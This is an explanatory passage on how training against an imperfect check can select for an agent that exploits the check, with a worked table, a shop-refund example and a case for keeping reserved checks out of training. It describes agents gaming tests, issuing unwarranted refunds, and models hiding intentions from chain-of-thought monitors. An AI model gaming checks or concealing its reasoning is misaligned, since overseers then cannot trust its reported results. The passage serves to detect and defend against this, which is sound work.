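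A simplified example shows how this can develop. At first, the agent does the task properly in 70% of attempts, fails in an ordinary way in 29.9%, and exploits a bug in the check in 0.1%. The check passes 90% of the proper work, 5% of the ordinary failures and all of the exploits. After each round, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the agent to produce the same mix. After k rounds, the ratio of exploits to proper work is

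(0.001 / 0.7) × (1 / 0.9)ᵏ.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that pass the check | Tasks actually done | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 90% | 99% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% | 22% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 2% | 98% |

The first 20 rounds of training remove nearly all the ordinary failures. After that, the agent gets worse at the task while its score keeps rising, because false rejections give exploits a small advantage over proper work in every round. If the check passed all proper work, exploits would stay at about 0.1%. A developer who worries only about false passes may therefore overlook a fault that rewards cheating.

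Real training is less regular, and an agent may learn to avoid the kinds of good work that the check rejects, for example by guessing the function names that tests expect. It may also discover new exploits or find an exploit easier than the task, and exploits could then spread even if the check never rejects good work. Choosing prompts by their pass rates is a milder form of the same selection, even if nobody retrains the model.

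A truth source that the agent can't forge doesn't fully solve this problem. If the shop rewards its agent in training when the payment company lists the requested refund, the agent could learn to refund every customer who asks, without checking whether they returned the goods. The payment record would be genuine, and the check would pass because the postcondition omitted the shop's conditions for a refund.

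### Keeping some readbacks out of training

One precaution is to reserve some readbacks and never use their results to reward the agent. The shop could train on the payment company's entries and have a person review a separate random sample to see whether the customers were entitled to their money. If the pass rate on the training check keeps rising while the rate on the reserved check stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to pass the training check without doing more of the task. Suppose the agent passes the training check in 95% of cases but the reserved check in only 80% of a sample of 200. The 95% confidence interval for the reserved check is about 74% to 86%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, though a gap of three points could easily be.

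METR makes a related argument about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against this text, because such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it might worry more if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. By the same reasoning, a high pass rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the check was used in training than if it was kept out of training.

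The comparison has limits, and METR did not test reserved readbacks. A model can hide an intention by changing what it writes, but that won't add a missing refund to the payment company's records. A readback of a direct record should therefore lose less of its value through training than a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Checks that use proxy records or incomplete postconditions are at greater risk of losing their value this way.

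The main drawback of keeping the reserved review out of training is that the developer gives up useful information. If only that review can detect refunds to customers who weren't entitled to them, the agent may keep issuing them. The shop can still correct each case it finds and hold back a new version that performs badly, but it can't train the agent on those verdicts. The shop also has to pay for a second check, and having a person review 200 refunds costs much more than running a database query.

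A reserved check also loses value with use. If the developer compares twenty versions of the agent and releases the one with the best reserved score, that score has become a target too. Reserved cases can leak into training by accident. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce solutions or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified tasks, which had been public for years. The shop should therefore keep the reserved cases and verdicts out of the transcripts it uses for training. Once a reserved check has influenced several releases, the developer can start training on it and write a replacement.
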